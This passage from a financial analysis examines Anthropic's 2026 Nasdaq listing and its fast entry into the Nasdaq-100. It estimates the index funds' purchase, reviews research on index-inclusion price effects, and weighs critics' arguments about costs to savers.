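| 19 November (actual) | 30 November | 10 December | 21 December |
| 20 November | 1 December | 11 December | 29 December at the earliest |
| 7 December | 15 December | 28 December | 29 December at the earliest |

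Anthropic began trading on the last day that qualified it for the December review, the earliest entry still open to it. If it had debuted on Friday 20 November, its seventh trading day would have fallen after the reference date, delaying entry by at least eight days. A debut on 9 November would have brought entry forward to 1 December, but the prospectus came out too late for a debut that early.

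Anthropic had good reason to finish by 20 November regardless of the index, because the following week contained Thanksgiving, when companies usually avoid selling shares. Missing the reference date would also have mattered little, since even a debut as late as 7 December could have led to entry before the end of the year. Anthropic may still have planned the timing around the index.

The earlier delays count against this view. If Anthropic had listed on any trading day in October, as the September reports suggested it might, it could have joined the index by 20 November. The postponement delayed its entry by at least a month. Anthropic may have had no choice, but quick entry to the index evidently did not take priority over everything else in the schedule.

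### What the old rules would have meant

The new rules mattered much more than any change in the date of the debut. For a November listing, the seasoning period would have been December, January and February. Anthropic could then have joined the index from March 2027, but only if a member left and Anthropic's float was at least 10%. As the largest eligible company outside the index, it would have been first in line for the vacancy.

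Without a vacancy, Anthropic would have had to wait for the annual reconstitution that takes effect on 20 December 2027. An October listing would have been too late for the 2026 review, which would have been open only to companies listed by the end of August. Nasdaq's changes therefore brought Anthropic's entry forward by ten weeks to a year.

Bloomberg Law's *Nasdaq Mulls New ‘Fast Entry’ Rule Ahead of Big IPOs Like SpaceX* (2026) compared the 15 trading days with a wait of at least three months. That comparison understates the change for a very large company with a small float, because the shortage of vacancies or the float rule could easily have made the wait much longer than three months.

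The old seasoning period still applies to most companies. A newcomer outside the top 40 has to trade for three full months before it can join, although one that grows into the top 40 can join at the next quarterly review. Nasdaq justifies the difference by saying that seasoning was meant to keep out small or little-known companies until the market had settled on a price for them. It expects a famous company's price to settle sooner because so many investors follow the company and trade its shares. This seems plausible as far as trading volume goes, but heavy trading does not show that 15 days is long enough to establish what an AI developer is worth.

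### What is known about the motive

The most direct evidence that a company wanted early entry concerns SpaceX. In early February 2026, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that SpaceX's advisers had contacted major index providers. According to the passage quoted in *IPO & (Almost) Immediate Index Inclusion*, the advisers wanted to discuss how SpaceX and other leading start-ups might "join key indexes sooner than normal".

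This is good evidence that early entry mattered to SpaceX, but it does not establish that SpaceX made early entry a condition of listing on Nasdaq. The advisers approached several index providers, which is consistent with anything from mild interest to an ultimatum.

It is also unclear whether Nasdaq or the advisers acted first. Nasdaq's online comment form has a label from January 2026, so Nasdaq had probably drafted the proposal before the consultation opened. The advisers could have approached Nasdaq before or after it drafted the proposal.

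Anthropic has not publicly explained why it chose Nasdaq, and its bankers do not seem to have done so either. The view that the index drew the company there is therefore an inference.

The timing of the rule change supports that inference less strongly than it first appears to. Nasdaq says it acted because companies now stay private for longer and are much larger when they list. An index meant to hold the largest non-financial companies on Nasdaq would have looked badly out of date if it had left out SpaceX and Anthropic for months, so Nasdaq would have had reason to change the rules even if both companies had already promised to list there. It also had an obvious commercial reason to make the exchange more attractive to them. Both motives would have led to the same rule at the same time, so the timing doesn't show which was stronger.

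Nasdaq's motive hardly matters to Anthropic's decision, though, because a rule can attract a company whatever the reason for its adoption. It matters more whether Anthropic would have chosen Nasdaq under the old rules, and some evidence suggests that it might have. Before Fast Entry, Nasdaq already led in money raised and listed large technology companies, and Walmart had moved its listing there.

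SK Hynix's choice of Nasdaq is especially hard to explain by how quickly a company can join the index. A foreign company whose shares trade at home usually lists depositary receipts in the United States, which are certificates a bank issues against those shares. Nasdaq ranks such a company by the value of its receipts alone. SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion, about a quarter of what Fast Entry requires, so it could not use the quick route unless it had many more receipts outstanding. Its decades of trading in Seoul would not have counted towards seasoning either. Ordinary membership may still have appealed to it, since a July listing was early enough for the December review. But the shorter wait probably did not bring SK Hynix to Nasdaq, so Nasdaq could win a very large listing without that advantage.

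Anthropic also did not have to list on Nasdaq at the outset to join the index. Fast Entry covers companies that switch from another exchange, on the same schedule of seven, ten and fifteen trading days. Had Anthropic started on the NYSE and moved later, it would have gone without index funds as shareholders during its first months, when they are most useful, and a planned switch would have been odd to explain to investors. Even so, a company that chooses the NYSE gives up only early membership in the index.

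The index was probably one of Anthropic's reasons. The two exchanges charge similar fees, which are trivial for a company of this size. The Fast Entry rule had been public for months before the decision, and SpaceX had shown in July that it worked. Bankers advising on a sale of more than $80 billion would have been careless not to raise it. It is much harder to say whether the index was decisive. The companies that could benefit most from Fast Entry were also large technology companies, which had other reasons to prefer Nasdaq, and two listings are too few to separate the explanations. A third such company on Nasdaq would add little evidence, but one that chose the NYSE and gave up early entry would give a much better indication of how much the index matters to companies choosing an exchange.

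## How much Anthropic stock the index funds must buy, and what that does to the price

Early entry to the Nasdaq-100 benefits Anthropic's shareholders mainly if the funds that follow the index buy a lot of stock and their buying raises the price. Published estimates of the purchase run from $4.6 billion to $12.7 billion. A rough calculation from Nasdaq's public rules gives a figure near the top of that range. The effect on the price is much harder to establish.

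### The cap at three times the float

In the index methodology, Nasdaq (2026) bases each company's weight on its modified market capitalization:

modified market capitalization = share price × the smaller of (listed shares outstanding) and (3 × free-floating shares)

A company counts at its full listed value if at least a third of its listed shares are in free float. Below a third, the cap applies, and the company's weight grows as more of its shares enter the free float.

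Nasdaq first proposed a cap of five times the float and lowered it to three after the consultation. Under the earlier rules, which had no cap, a company with the minimum 10% float entered the index at its full listed value, ten times the value of the shares the public could trade.

Some readers took "three times the float" to mean that funds would need more shares than exist. Nasdaq answers this in its Q&A with a hypothetical company worth $1 trillion, all of it in listed shares, that has just sold 6% to the public:

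1. The float is worth $60 billion, and three times that is $180 billion. This is less than $1 trillion, so the company counts at $180 billion.
2. In March 2026, $180 billion corresponded to a weight of about 1% in the index.
3. Funds with $600 billion that track the index would put about 1% of their money into the company, or $6 billion.
4. That is 0.6% of the whole company and 10% of its float.

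The 10% doesn't depend on a capped company's float or share price. Doubling the float would double both the company's weight and the funds' purchase, so the fraction of the float they buy would stay the same. That fraction is three times the funds' assets divided by the value that corresponds to a weight of 100%. If $180 billion corresponds to a weight of 1%, that value is about $18 trillion, and 3 × $600 billion ÷ $18 trillion is 10%. With the original cap of five times the float, the funds would have had to buy about 17%.

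The $18 trillion is well below the combined market value of the index's members. Nasdaq limits the weights of the largest companies and spreads the excess over the others, so a dollar of market value carries more index weight in a mid-sized company than in one of the largest.

### How many Anthropic shares count

The underwriters quickly exercised their over-allotment option. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that they had bought all 147 million extra shares, bringing the total sold to 1.127 billion. The offering raised about $93.5 billion, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026), a summary of the company's notice. This exceeds SpaceX's final total, making it the record for an initial public offering.

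Nasdaq measures a Fast Entry company's float at the close of its seventh trading day, which for Anthropic was 30 November. Nasdaq may count over-allotment shares if the banks have exercised the option by then and the documents show it. Anthropic's listing met both conditions, so 1.127 billion shares is a sensible estimate of the float.

The real number could be somewhat higher because Nasdaq may count some employee stock as float. *Hedge Funds Are Positioning for an Estimated $19 Billion Index-Inclusion Trade* (2026), a hedge-fund news site's article relaying Reuters, says that employees with about 15% of the company were allowed to sell some of their shares right away. The 313 million Class N shares that Anthropic placed privately also had no lock-up, but they should make no difference for now because the class is not listed.

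The total number of Anthropic shares is less clear. MarketWatch put the company's market value at $1.58 trillion on 3 December, when the shares closed at $121.04, which implies about 13 billion shares. But the usual figure of $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83 implies about 18 billion. The two valuations probably count different things, and the $1.5 trillion figure may include employees' options and other shares that Anthropic hasn't issued yet. The hedge-fund article supports this explanation, because it describes the planned 825 million shares as about 6% of those outstanding, which fits 13 billion, but in the same passage gives a valuation that implies 18 billion.

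The sold shares are therefore 8.6% of the company on the narrow count and 6.2% on the wide one. Either way, the float is far below a third, so the difference between the counts doesn't affect the index calculation. The cap would stop applying only if Anthropic had fewer than 3.4 billion listed shares.

The relevant price is the close on 30 November. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic pourrait intégrer le Nasdaq 100 en décembre* (2026), an article dated 1 December on a French markets site, appears beside a share price of $105.97, up 0.28%. The previous close was therefore probably about $106, which would value three times the float at roughly $358 billion.

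### Two ways to set the weight

Nasdaq has two methods for turning that value into a weight. For companies that join between reviews, or at the March, June and September reviews, it interpolates between the new company's neighbours in the index. Suppose the next smallest member has a modified market capitalization of x₀ and a weight of y₀, and the next largest has x₁ and y₁. A newcomer with the value x then gets the weight

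y = y₀ + (x − x₀) × (y₁ − y₀) ÷ (x₁ − x₀)

If the companies ranked just below and above a newcomer were worth $340 billion and $380 billion, with index weights of 1.9% and 2.1%, a newcomer worth $358 billion would enter at 1.99%. Interpolating between the two weights keeps the newcomer in its proper rank, and Nasdaq doesn't have to recalculate the whole index.

In December Nasdaq recalculates the whole index. It divides each member's modified market capitalization by the total, then applies one set of limits to companies and another to individual securities. If any company exceeds 24%, Nasdaq cuts the largest to no more than 20%, and if the companies above 4.5% add up to 48% or more, it cuts their combined weight to 40%. Nasdaq applies the limits on securities only at the annual review. If any security starts above 15%, it caps each one at 14%, and if the five largest add up to 40% or more,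 it cuts their combined weight to 38.5%.

The December method should apply to Anthropic, because its seventh trading day was also the review's reference date and it joins the index with the review. The methodology is slightly ambiguous, since its Fast Entry section prescribes interpolation with no exception for December, while its annual review section gives every security a new weight from scratch. The choice should make little difference. Anthropic is far too small by this measure for the limits to affect it directly, and the new weights of mid-sized members should be nearly proportional to their value, so interpolation would give almost the same weight.

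### The purchase

The table applies Nasdaq's March ratio, in which $180 billion corresponds to 1%, to Anthropic. For fund assets, it uses the $640 billion held at the end of 2025 by exchange-traded products that track the Nasdaq-100 and closely related indexes.

| Float and share price | Three times the float | Weight | Funds' purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 825 million at $74 (the planned offering, middle of the price range) | $183 billion | 1.0% | $6.5 billion |
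| 980 million at $83 (base offering, offer price) | $244 billion | 1.4% | $8.7 billion |
| 980 million at $106 (base offering, 30 November) | $312 billion | 1.7% | $11.1 billion |
| 1,127 million at $106 (with the over-allotment shares, 30 November) | $358 billion | 2.0% | $12.7 billion |

The last row best matches the rules. It comes to about 120 million shares, or 10.7% of the float.

The index's ratio of value to weight has surely changed since March, because SpaceX joined the index and technology shares swung widely. The funds' assets have changed too. A general rise in the market increases both numbers, so its effect roughly cancels out, but the effect of new money flowing into the funds does not. The purchase would be $11.9 billion if the funds held $600 billion, and $15.9 billion if they held the $800 billion that Nasdaq now gives for all products tracking the index.

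The dollar amount also depends on the day the funds buy. Nasdaq fixes the weights using prices on the reference date, and after that the funds need a nearly constant number of shares even if Anthropic's price changes. At $121.04 a share, the same 120 million shares would cost about $14.5 billion.

### Why the published estimates differ

JPMorgan's estimate has the clearest origin. In a note on 1 December, the bank expected index funds to buy about $12.7 billion of Anthropic stock, according to ABC Bourse. 金融界's *Anthropic(ANT.US)将于本月获纳入纳指100，数十亿美元被动买盘蓄势待发* (2026) gives the figure as more than $12 billion and names the analyst, Min Moon. The note came out the day after the reference date, when the price and the full share count were both known. The estimate matches the table to the nearest $100 million, which is partly luck because the inputs are so rough, but the match suggests that JPMorgan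 used much the same method.

The figure of about $6 billion is harder to trace. Inquisitr took it from Investing.com, which credited unnamed "market estimates" and expected $4.5 billion to come from one fund, the Invesco QQQ Trust. The figure circulated on 3 December but looks older, because the planned 825 million shares at $74, the middle of the original price range, give $6.1 billion when combined with the $600 billion in Nasdaq's example. Anthropic then sold 37% more shares, counting the over-allotment, and the price on the reference date was 43% higher than $74. Together, these changes would double the estimate. Someone may instead have taken the $6 billion directly from Nasdaq's example, which describes a company much like Anthropic.

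The lowest estimate, roughly $4.6 billion, is also the least well sourced. *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (Faisal, 2026) attributes it to Bloomberg Intelligence without a date or a link. The figure may cover only the Invesco fund, which is expected to buy $4.5 billion on its own, or it may come from an early calculation that used a smaller float. In either case, it is too low for all the funds under the rules and share count that applied on 30 November.

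Larger totals in the press include buying by funds that follow other indexes. Two days before the debut, the bank Berenberg expected funds that follow any of the major indexes to buy more than $19 billion of the stock within a month, Business Standard reported. Intropic, a firm that analyses index changes, expected such funds to take 29% of the shares in the IPO. By the table's method, Nasdaq-100 funds need 10.7% of the float, a little over a third of Intropic's total. Most of the remaining buying would have happened on the NYSE too, since the Russell and MSCI indexes do not require a Nasdaq listing.

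### Shares coming the other way

Anthropic joins the index when the market opens on Monday 21 December, so funds that want to match the index exactly will buy near the close on Friday 18 December. They will also make many other trades that day. JPMorgan expects the whole review to generate about $83 billion of trading, with at least five companies joining and five leaving. It predicts that CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, will be among those leaving.

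Three days earlier, on 15 December, a lock-up expires on as many as 303 million Anthropic shares, 金融界 reports, citing the prospectus. Many holders will keep their stock, but if they sold 40% of the 303 million shares, that would cover the Nasdaq-100 funds' entire purchase.

The newly free shares will not raise Anthropic's weight in December, because Nasdaq counts only changes that have happened by the reference date. They can count at the March review. If all 303 million became float, the funds would then need to buy up to about 32 million more shares. More lock-ups end in stages over the following 12 months, so the funds will keep buying, after a delay, roughly one share for every nine or ten released.

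### Research on whether joining an index raises a price

In textbook finance, buying a company's stock should hardly move the price if the purchase reveals nothing new about the company. If the price rose, other investors would sell the overpriced stock and buy something similar. Index additions are a good test of this because index funds must buy the stock for reasons that have little to do with the company's prospects.

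Shleifer (1986), in *Do Demand Curves for Stocks Slope Down?*, studied companies that joined the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, between 1976 and 1983. Their shares rose by nearly 3% more than the market when the index provider announced the addition, and the gain lasted for at least ten trading days. The gain was larger where index funds bought more. Harris and Gurel (1986), in *Price and Volume Effects Associated with Changes in the S&P 500 List*, found a similar jump of just over 3%, but almost all of it disappeared within two weeks. The disagreement matters to long-term shareholders because a lasting rise makes them richer, while a brief one mostly benefits whoever sells to the funds.

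A later study is more relevant to Anthropic because it concerns float. In 1996 the Toronto Stock Exchange changed its definition of public float, which raised the weights of 31 companies in its main index without revealing anything new about them. Kaul, Mehrotra and Morck (2000), in *Demand Curves for Stocks Do Slope Down*, found that these shares gained 2.3% more than expected in the week of the change and that the gain did not reverse. This is cleaner evidence than an ordinary addition, which might signal that the index committee thinks well of a company, but the sample is small because it covers only Canadian stocks in a single week.

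The effect has since shrunk almost to nothing for the S&P 500. In *The Disappearing Index Effect* (2022), Greenwood and Sammon compared four decades of changes to the index. The average abnormal gain on joining grew to more than 7% in the 1990s and then fell below 1% in the 2010s, even though index funds held a much larger share of the market by then. One cause they discuss is that many newcomers now move up from S&P's index of mid-sized companies, so funds that follow the smaller index sell as the others buy. Another is that traders have become better at predicting additions and at holding stock ready for the funds.

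Anthropic shares some of these conditions. Its entry was extremely predictable, so hedge funds had time to buy early and good reason to hold stock to sell on 18 December. But Anthropic is not moving up from a smaller index whose funds would have to sell, and its float is an unusually small part of the company. It also has few close substitutes, since no other company listed in the United States focuses as purely on developing AI models. *Does Arbitrage Flatten Demand Curves for Stocks?* (Wurgler and Zhuravskaya, 2002) found that prices jumped more for S&P 500 additions without close substitutes, presumably because traders find it riskier to bet against a stock they cannot offset with a similar one.

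A rough calculation suggests a price rise of about 1% if all of Anthropic's outstanding shares count as supply, and more than 10% if only the float does. In Shleifer's sample, index funds bought about 3% of a company's shares and the price rose by about 3%, or one for one. The Nasdaq-100 funds need 0.9% of Anthropic's outstanding shares, or 10.7% of the float. More recent research on the S&P 500 favours a rise near or below 1%.

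Even a lasting 1% rise in the share price would be worth about $16 billion to Anthropic's shareholders at the price of 3 December. That is far more than any difference in exchange fees, so the index could have been a sensible reason to prefer Nasdaq even if the expected effect was small and doubtful.

### SpaceX's fall on entry

SpaceX is the closest precedent. Its shares had risen 50% above the offer price by their third day of trading. They joined the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, about a week after the debut and the Nasdaq-100 on 7 July. Index funds bought about $8.5 billion of the stock in July, according to Parekh, roughly a tenth of what the IPO raised.

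SpaceX fell by nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq-100, according to a Reuters report in The Queenslander's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026). It lost about 15% over its first six sessions in the index. The hedge-fund article, citing Yahoo Finance, attributes the decline to traders who had bought early and sold to the index funds.

That explanation is plausible. Funds that wanted to match the index had to own the shares by the close on 6 July, so the fall began just as their extra demand ended. Harris and Gurel's result would predict a rise before entry and a fall afterwards. But a newly listed stock that had jumped 50% in three days could easily have fallen in July anyway. The index's contribution is hard to measure because no similar company went public at the same time and stayed out of the index. The 15% fall is also not adjusted for market movements,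 so it may partly reflect a general decline in technology shares.

The most prominent use of Fast Entry had ended in a price drop two months before the first reports of Anthropic's choice, so Anthropic and its bankers knew about it. If they chose Nasdaq partly for the index, they either expected a better result or cared more about gaining steady shareholders than about the price in the first week.

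### Anthropic's fall and recovery

Faisal reports that Anthropic's shares fell 13% on their second day of trading and reached a low of $81.91 on 24 November, just under the offer price. They closed below $83 on 25 November but had climbed to $121.04 by 3 December, above the first-day opening price of $111.50.

Much of the recovery came in the two trading sessions after Thanksgiving, 26 November. By the close on the 30th, the price had risen by more than a quarter, to about $106. MSCI, whose indexes many international funds follow, had moved Anthropic's addition forward to that close. Index buying may well have helped, but the shares rose another 14% over the next three sessions, after the MSCI funds had finished buying, so those funds were probably not the main cause.

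Other strong influences pushed the price in both directions. 金融界 attributes the November fall to a general retreat from AI stocks and mentions worries about high valuations, a dispute surrounding Nvidia and the prospect of tighter regulation after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. Nasdaq's main market index had also recovered by early December. A standard event study depends on an estimate of how far a company's shares normally move with the market, and Anthropic has too little history as a public company for anyone to make that estimate reliably.

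Nasdaq announced the addition after the close on 3 December. According to Inquisitr, the shares rose 8% in that day's regular session and then about 2% in after-hours trading, so only the later 2% could be a direct reaction to the announcement. Parekh describes the 8% gain as a response to the news, but it came before the announcement. Some buyers may have expected the addition, since JPMorgan had predicted it two days before.

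Two per cent of Anthropic's market value is about $32 billion, more than twice what the funds will have to spend. But after-hours trading is thin, so a few orders can move the price. Investors also learned very little from the announcement, because anyone could have worked out Anthropic's eligibility and entry date from the published rules. If index demand had raised the price, it would probably have done so gradually over the preceding weeks, or even before the IPO, by increasing what investors were willing to pay for the shares.

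The longer wait may also soften the effect. Carsten Hesse, Berenberg's head of index events, expected the later dates to produce a "slightly less squeezy share price situation" than SpaceX's. It will be hard to tell what caused any price move in the week of 14 December. A fall could be due to the expiring lock-up. If the shares rise until Friday's close and drop on Monday, they will have repeated SpaceX's pattern, and comparing them with other AI stocks over the same days could at least show whether the whole sector moved.

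## The objection that early index entry costs savers

If index funds pay more for Anthropic's shares because they have to buy early, the extra money comes from the funds' investors, many of whom are saving for retirement. In 2026 private investors, state officials and a senator objected to Fast Entry on those savers' behalf. Most of them wrote about SpaceX, months before anyone reported Anthropic's choice, but their arguments apply to any very large company that lists on Nasdaq with a small float.

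### The critics' case

*Letter Type B*, a form letter to the SEC against Nasdaq's original proposal, gives the fullest version of the objection. It argues that three months of trading give investors time to form their own view of a company's value. After 15 trading days the market has barely begun to do so, yet index funds must buy at whatever the price is. Because few shares are available, the funds' orders push the price up. The insiders who hold the rest of the stock can then sell when their lock-ups expire, at a price the funds helped to raise. The letter calls this "exit liquidity", meaning a ready buyer for holders who want to sell.

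The letter overstates how much the funds would have to buy. Its example is a company worth $1.75 trillion with a 5% float, which the proposal would have counted at $437.5 billion. The senders expected a company of roughly that size to make up 5% to 10% of the index. At the ratio Nasdaq gave for March 2026, $437.5 billion would be about 2.4% of the index. The sequence they describe could still happen with a smaller weight.

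Writing as a private investor, Møgedal (2026) argued in *SR-NASDAQ-2026-004* that hedge funds would buy before the index funds did, leaving long-term savers to pay the higher price. *Letter Type C*, a shorter form letter, objected to the final version of the rules and asked for an analysis of its effect on the market.

Professional investors and commentators were uneasy too. Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, warned about the consequences for retirement accounts. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian and former finance professor, wrote a column about "special treatment" for SpaceX. Robin Wigglesworth of the Financial Times asked why S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the S&P 500, was considering a similar change.

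### The filing that the letters answered

Many senders addressed their letters to the wrong filing, SR-NASDAQ-2026-004, which Møgedal took to be the one that permitted entry after 15 days. In that filing, Nasdaq (2026) proposed to remove companies from the exchange if the total value of their listed shares stayed below $5 million for 30 consecutive business days. Anthropic was worth more than 200,000 times that threshold at its offer price.

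The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Order Instituting Proceedings* (2026) describes the index letters in a footnote as "not germane to the proposal". The SEC approved the $5 million rule on 22 July, according to the law firm Manatt's *SEC Approves Nasdaq’s New $5 Million MVLS Continued Listing Standard*, but a possible review by the Commission itself then put it on hold. *Investor Objection* (2026) shows that at least one investor sent a similar complaint under another file number.

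The footnote doesn't settle whether the SEC has any authority over an index. An exchange must file changes to its rules with the SEC, which can reject them. The Nasdaq-100's methodology is not one of those rules, and Nasdaq's index business, Nasdaq Global Indexes, approved the 2026 changes itself.

The SEC has some power over index providers, which are subject to fraud law. In 2021, S&P Dow Jones Indices paid $9 million to settle SEC charges over an undisclosed feature of a volatility index. But providers generally don't register as investment advisers, because the law exempts publishers of impersonal information. The SEC asked for comments on that position in 2022. *Index Providers as Investment Advisers*, a comment that uses SpaceX as a case study, urges the SEC to reopen the inquiry. Registration would give Nasdaq a legal duty to the people it advised, but it isn't obvious who they would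 be, because savers choose a fund and the fund's managers choose the index.

### What public officials asked for

The most detailed official challenge came on 10 June, two days before SpaceX began trading. The Oregon State Treasurer's *Request for Answers Concerning the Nasdaq-100 Fast-Entry Rule* (2026), which the treasurer of Illinois and the comptroller of Maryland also signed, asked Nasdaq whether it had studied the rule's effect on fund investors. If it had not, the officials wanted it to pause the rule until it did. They also asked whether SpaceX or its advisers had helped shape the rule.

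Officials from New York, Illinois and Maryland sent a similar request to FTSE Russell, which runs the Russell indexes. Their funds held more than $600 billion, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Letter to the London Stock Exchange Group and FTSE Russell* (2026).

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Nasdaq and three other index providers the next day. In the letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she named Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies expected to follow SpaceX. She asked whether any of them had lobbied for the changes and requested answers by 26 June.

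A Nasdaq spokesman responded to the state officials through the press, saying the changes "were not designed for any single company", according to Reuters' *States challenge Nasdaq, FTSE Russell for fast-tracking SpaceX* (2026). His response didn't answer the question about a study, and Nasdaq doesn't seem to have published one.

Nasdaq did not have to act on any of these letters, and SpaceX joined the index on 7 July. No regulator or congressional committee seems to have taken formal action against the rule by early December. The critics did better with S&P Dow Jones Indices, which had considered halving its 12-month wait for the largest companies and exempting them from its float and profitability tests. In June it dropped the plan for the S&P 500, though it relaxed the float rules of some broader indexes.

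### Whether 15 days is long enough

Nasdaq mainly defends the shorter wait by arguing that heavy trading in a famous company settles its price quickly. Anthropic's first ten trading days don't support this very well. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), but the price fell by more than a quarter within four sessions. It then rose 48% from its low by 3 December. Swings that large suggest investors still disagreed widely about the company's value.

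Three months might not have been long enough either. Loughran and Ritter (1995) found in *The New Issues Puzzle* that shares of companies that went public in the United States between 1970 and 1990 returned an average of only 5% a year over the next five years, well below those of similar-sized companies that had not issued stock. In Ritter's later tables of IPO returns, new companies roughly keep pace with others of their size for the first six months, then fall behind.

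On average, then, a fund that waited three months would have avoided little of the loss. A one-year wait, like the S&P 500's, would have avoided more of it. Even that benefit may not apply to Anthropic, because Brav and Gompers (1997), in *Myth or Reality? The Long-Run Underperformance of Initial Public Offerings*, traced the weak returns mainly to small companies without venture-capital backing.

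The state officials worried more specifically that index funds might buy in the first weeks, while underwriters were supporting the share price, as an SEC rule called Regulation M allows. This objection is weak in Anthropic's case. The underwriters can't make supporting bids above the offer price of $83, and the shares were trading far above that when Nasdaq announced the addition. The underwriters had also used their whole over-allotment option by 20 November, which should have left them with no shares to buy back.

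The officials' point about short selling is stronger. An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can borrow it, sell it and buy it back later, but shares are hard to borrow in the first weeks after an IPO. The most pessimistic investors may therefore have little influence on the price the funds pay.

### From a multiplier of five to a cap of three

Critics saw the proposed multiplier of five as a way to pretend that more shares were available than there were. Nasdaq replied that some of them had misunderstood the old index, which gave any company above the 10% minimum its full weight, up to ten times its float. Nasdaq therefore described a multiplier of five as "more conservative" than the existing method. It lowered the multiplier to three after some respondents asked for a lower limit.

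Nasdaq also argued that the limit made a minimum float unnecessary. The 10% minimum had created what Nasdaq called a "revolving door" for companies close to it, since a small change in float could move them between full weight and none.

The table compares the rules by how much of a company's float the Nasdaq-100 funds would have to buy. It uses the same assumptions as the estimate that those funds will buy $12.7 billion of Anthropic stock.

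| Float as a share of listed stock | Old rule (June 2024 to April 2026) | Proposed cap of five | Final cap of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none, company excluded | 18% | 11% |
| 10% | 36% | 18% | 11% |
| 14.6% (Anthropic) | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 18% | 18% | 11% |
| 50% | 7% | 7% | 7% |

So Nasdaq's claim is right for a company whose float is between 10% and a third of its listed stock, but wrong for a company with a float below 10%, which the old rule excluded.

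Anthropic would probably have met the old minimum float requirement, even though its IPO covered only about 7.4% of its shares, or 8.4% with the over-allotment. The old test compared the float with listed stock alone, and Anthropic listed only its Class A shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a second large class, Class N, which has no votes and belongs mainly to strategic business partners. After the offering there were about 7.73 billion Class A shares and 5.64 billion Class N shares, according to MarketWatch. The 1.127 billion shares sold were 14.6% of Class A.

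Anthropic would then have counted at the full value of its Class A stock, about $819 billion at the 30 November price. Its weight would have been about 4.5%, and the funds would have had to buy about $29 billion of its stock, more than twice what they need under the cap. The new rules therefore make Anthropic's entry smaller as well as earlier. SpaceX sold less than 5% of its stock and would have failed the old test unless unlisted classes made up about half of the company.

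This makes one of the critics' requests look odd. *Letter Type B* asked Nasdaq to keep the 10% minimum and drop the multiplier, which would have left companies like Anthropic at full weight once they had completed their three months. The letter's alternative, weighting companies by their actual float, would have protected savers much better by putting Anthropic at about 0.7% of the index and cutting the purchase to roughly $4.2 billion.

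The state officials were also mistaken when they wrote that Nasdaq was removing protections "that have existed for decades". The minimum float was less than two years old.

The Vietnamese carmaker VinFast, which they cite as an example of the danger, briefly reached a value of about $200 billion in 2023 and then collapsed. Its founder controlled about 99% of the shares, so the cap of three times the float would have counted it at no more than about $6 billion.

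### Anthropic's lock-up schedule

The critics expected insiders to be able to sell 90 to 180 days after an IPO, but Anthropic's first lock-up expires after 26 days, and some holders could sell immediately. MarketWatch reports the following schedule from the prospectus. The last column applies Nasdaq's rule that a review counts only shares already free to trade on its reference date.

| Date | Shares that become free to sell | First index review that can count them |
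|---|---|---|
| First trading day | up to 315 million, held by employees and other insiders except the founders | December 2026 |
| 15 December 2026 | up to 303 million | March 2027 |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | March 2027 |
| 19 January | 353 million | March 2027 |
| 2 February | 353 million | March 2027 |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | March or June 2027, depending on the date |
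| In stages after each later earnings report | the rest | June 2027 onwards |

By 2 February, these releases could raise the number of shares free to trade from 1.127 billion to about 2.75 billion. The lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, which is more than Anthropic has issued because the total includes stock options and other rights to future shares.

Nasdaq updates the float of a capped company only at the quarterly reviews. In Nasdaq's example, a company's float grows from 500 million shares in June to 750 million in September while the price rises from $130 to $140. The value used to set its index weight rises from $195 billion to $315 billion, so index funds must buy more shares at a higher price.

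Anthropic's next adjustment should have a reference date of 26 February, with new weights applying from 22 March. If Nasdaq counted all 2.75 billion shares as float, they would make up more than a third of Class A, so the cap would no longer apply. The funds would then need about 275 million shares, up from about 120 million in December. The extra 155 million equal about 12% of the stock released between 15 December and 2 February.

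The actual purchase in March will probably be smaller, because Nasdaq can leave out shares that insiders and strategic investors still hold after a lock-up ends. Once the float passes a third of Class A, further lock-up releases don't raise the weight by themselves. The weight can still grow when holders of Class N sell, because their shares then generally convert to Class A. The Nasdaq-100 funds will buy some of what insiders sell, but they are much too small to buy most of it.

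The timing supports the critics' objection for the 15 December batch, because its holders can sell to the funds three days later. Holders whose shares are released in January and February would have to wait until March for any extra demand from index funds, and the price might have fallen by then.

*The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (Field and Hanka, 2001) examined 1,948 lock-ups and found that prices fell about 1.5% more than expected around the expiry. The drop is surprising because everyone knows the date in advance. It is small, but Anthropic's releases are unusually large compared with its float. Under the old rules, the funds could not have bought before March, and by then they could have seen how the market absorbed the first four expiries.

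### How much savers could lose

Anthropic's small weight in the index limits the damage to each saver. A saver with $10,000 in a Nasdaq-100 fund will own about $200 of Anthropic stock. If the fund pays 10% too much, the saver loses about $20. A 15% loss, about as much as SpaceX's shares fell in their first six sessions in the index, would cost $30. Across all the funds, a 15% loss on a $12.7 billion purchase would be about $1.9 billion, and most of that would go to the hedge funds and other investors who sold the funds their shares.

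Savers are unlikely to notice a loss like this, because the index adds the share at the same closing price the fund pays. Petajisto (2011), in *The Index Premium and Its Hidden Cost for Index Funds*, estimated that changes in index membership cost investors in S&P 500 funds at least 0.21% to 0.28% a year between 1990 and 2005. The cost was higher for the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies. The S&P 500 cost has probably fallen since, because joining that index now moves prices much less.

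Waiting still seems to raise returns slightly. *Earning Alpha by Avoiding the Index Rebalancing Crowd* (Arnott and colleagues, 2023) found that a fund could gain up to 0.23 percentage points a year by trading before the index funds or by delaying its trades by three to 12 months. This supports the critics' preference for a longer wait, but the study covers ordinary index changes. Few companies have joined an index within weeks of an IPO this large, so nobody can say with much confidence whether Fast Entry costs savers more than a later entry would. If Anthropic's shares keep rising, the funds will have gained by buying early.

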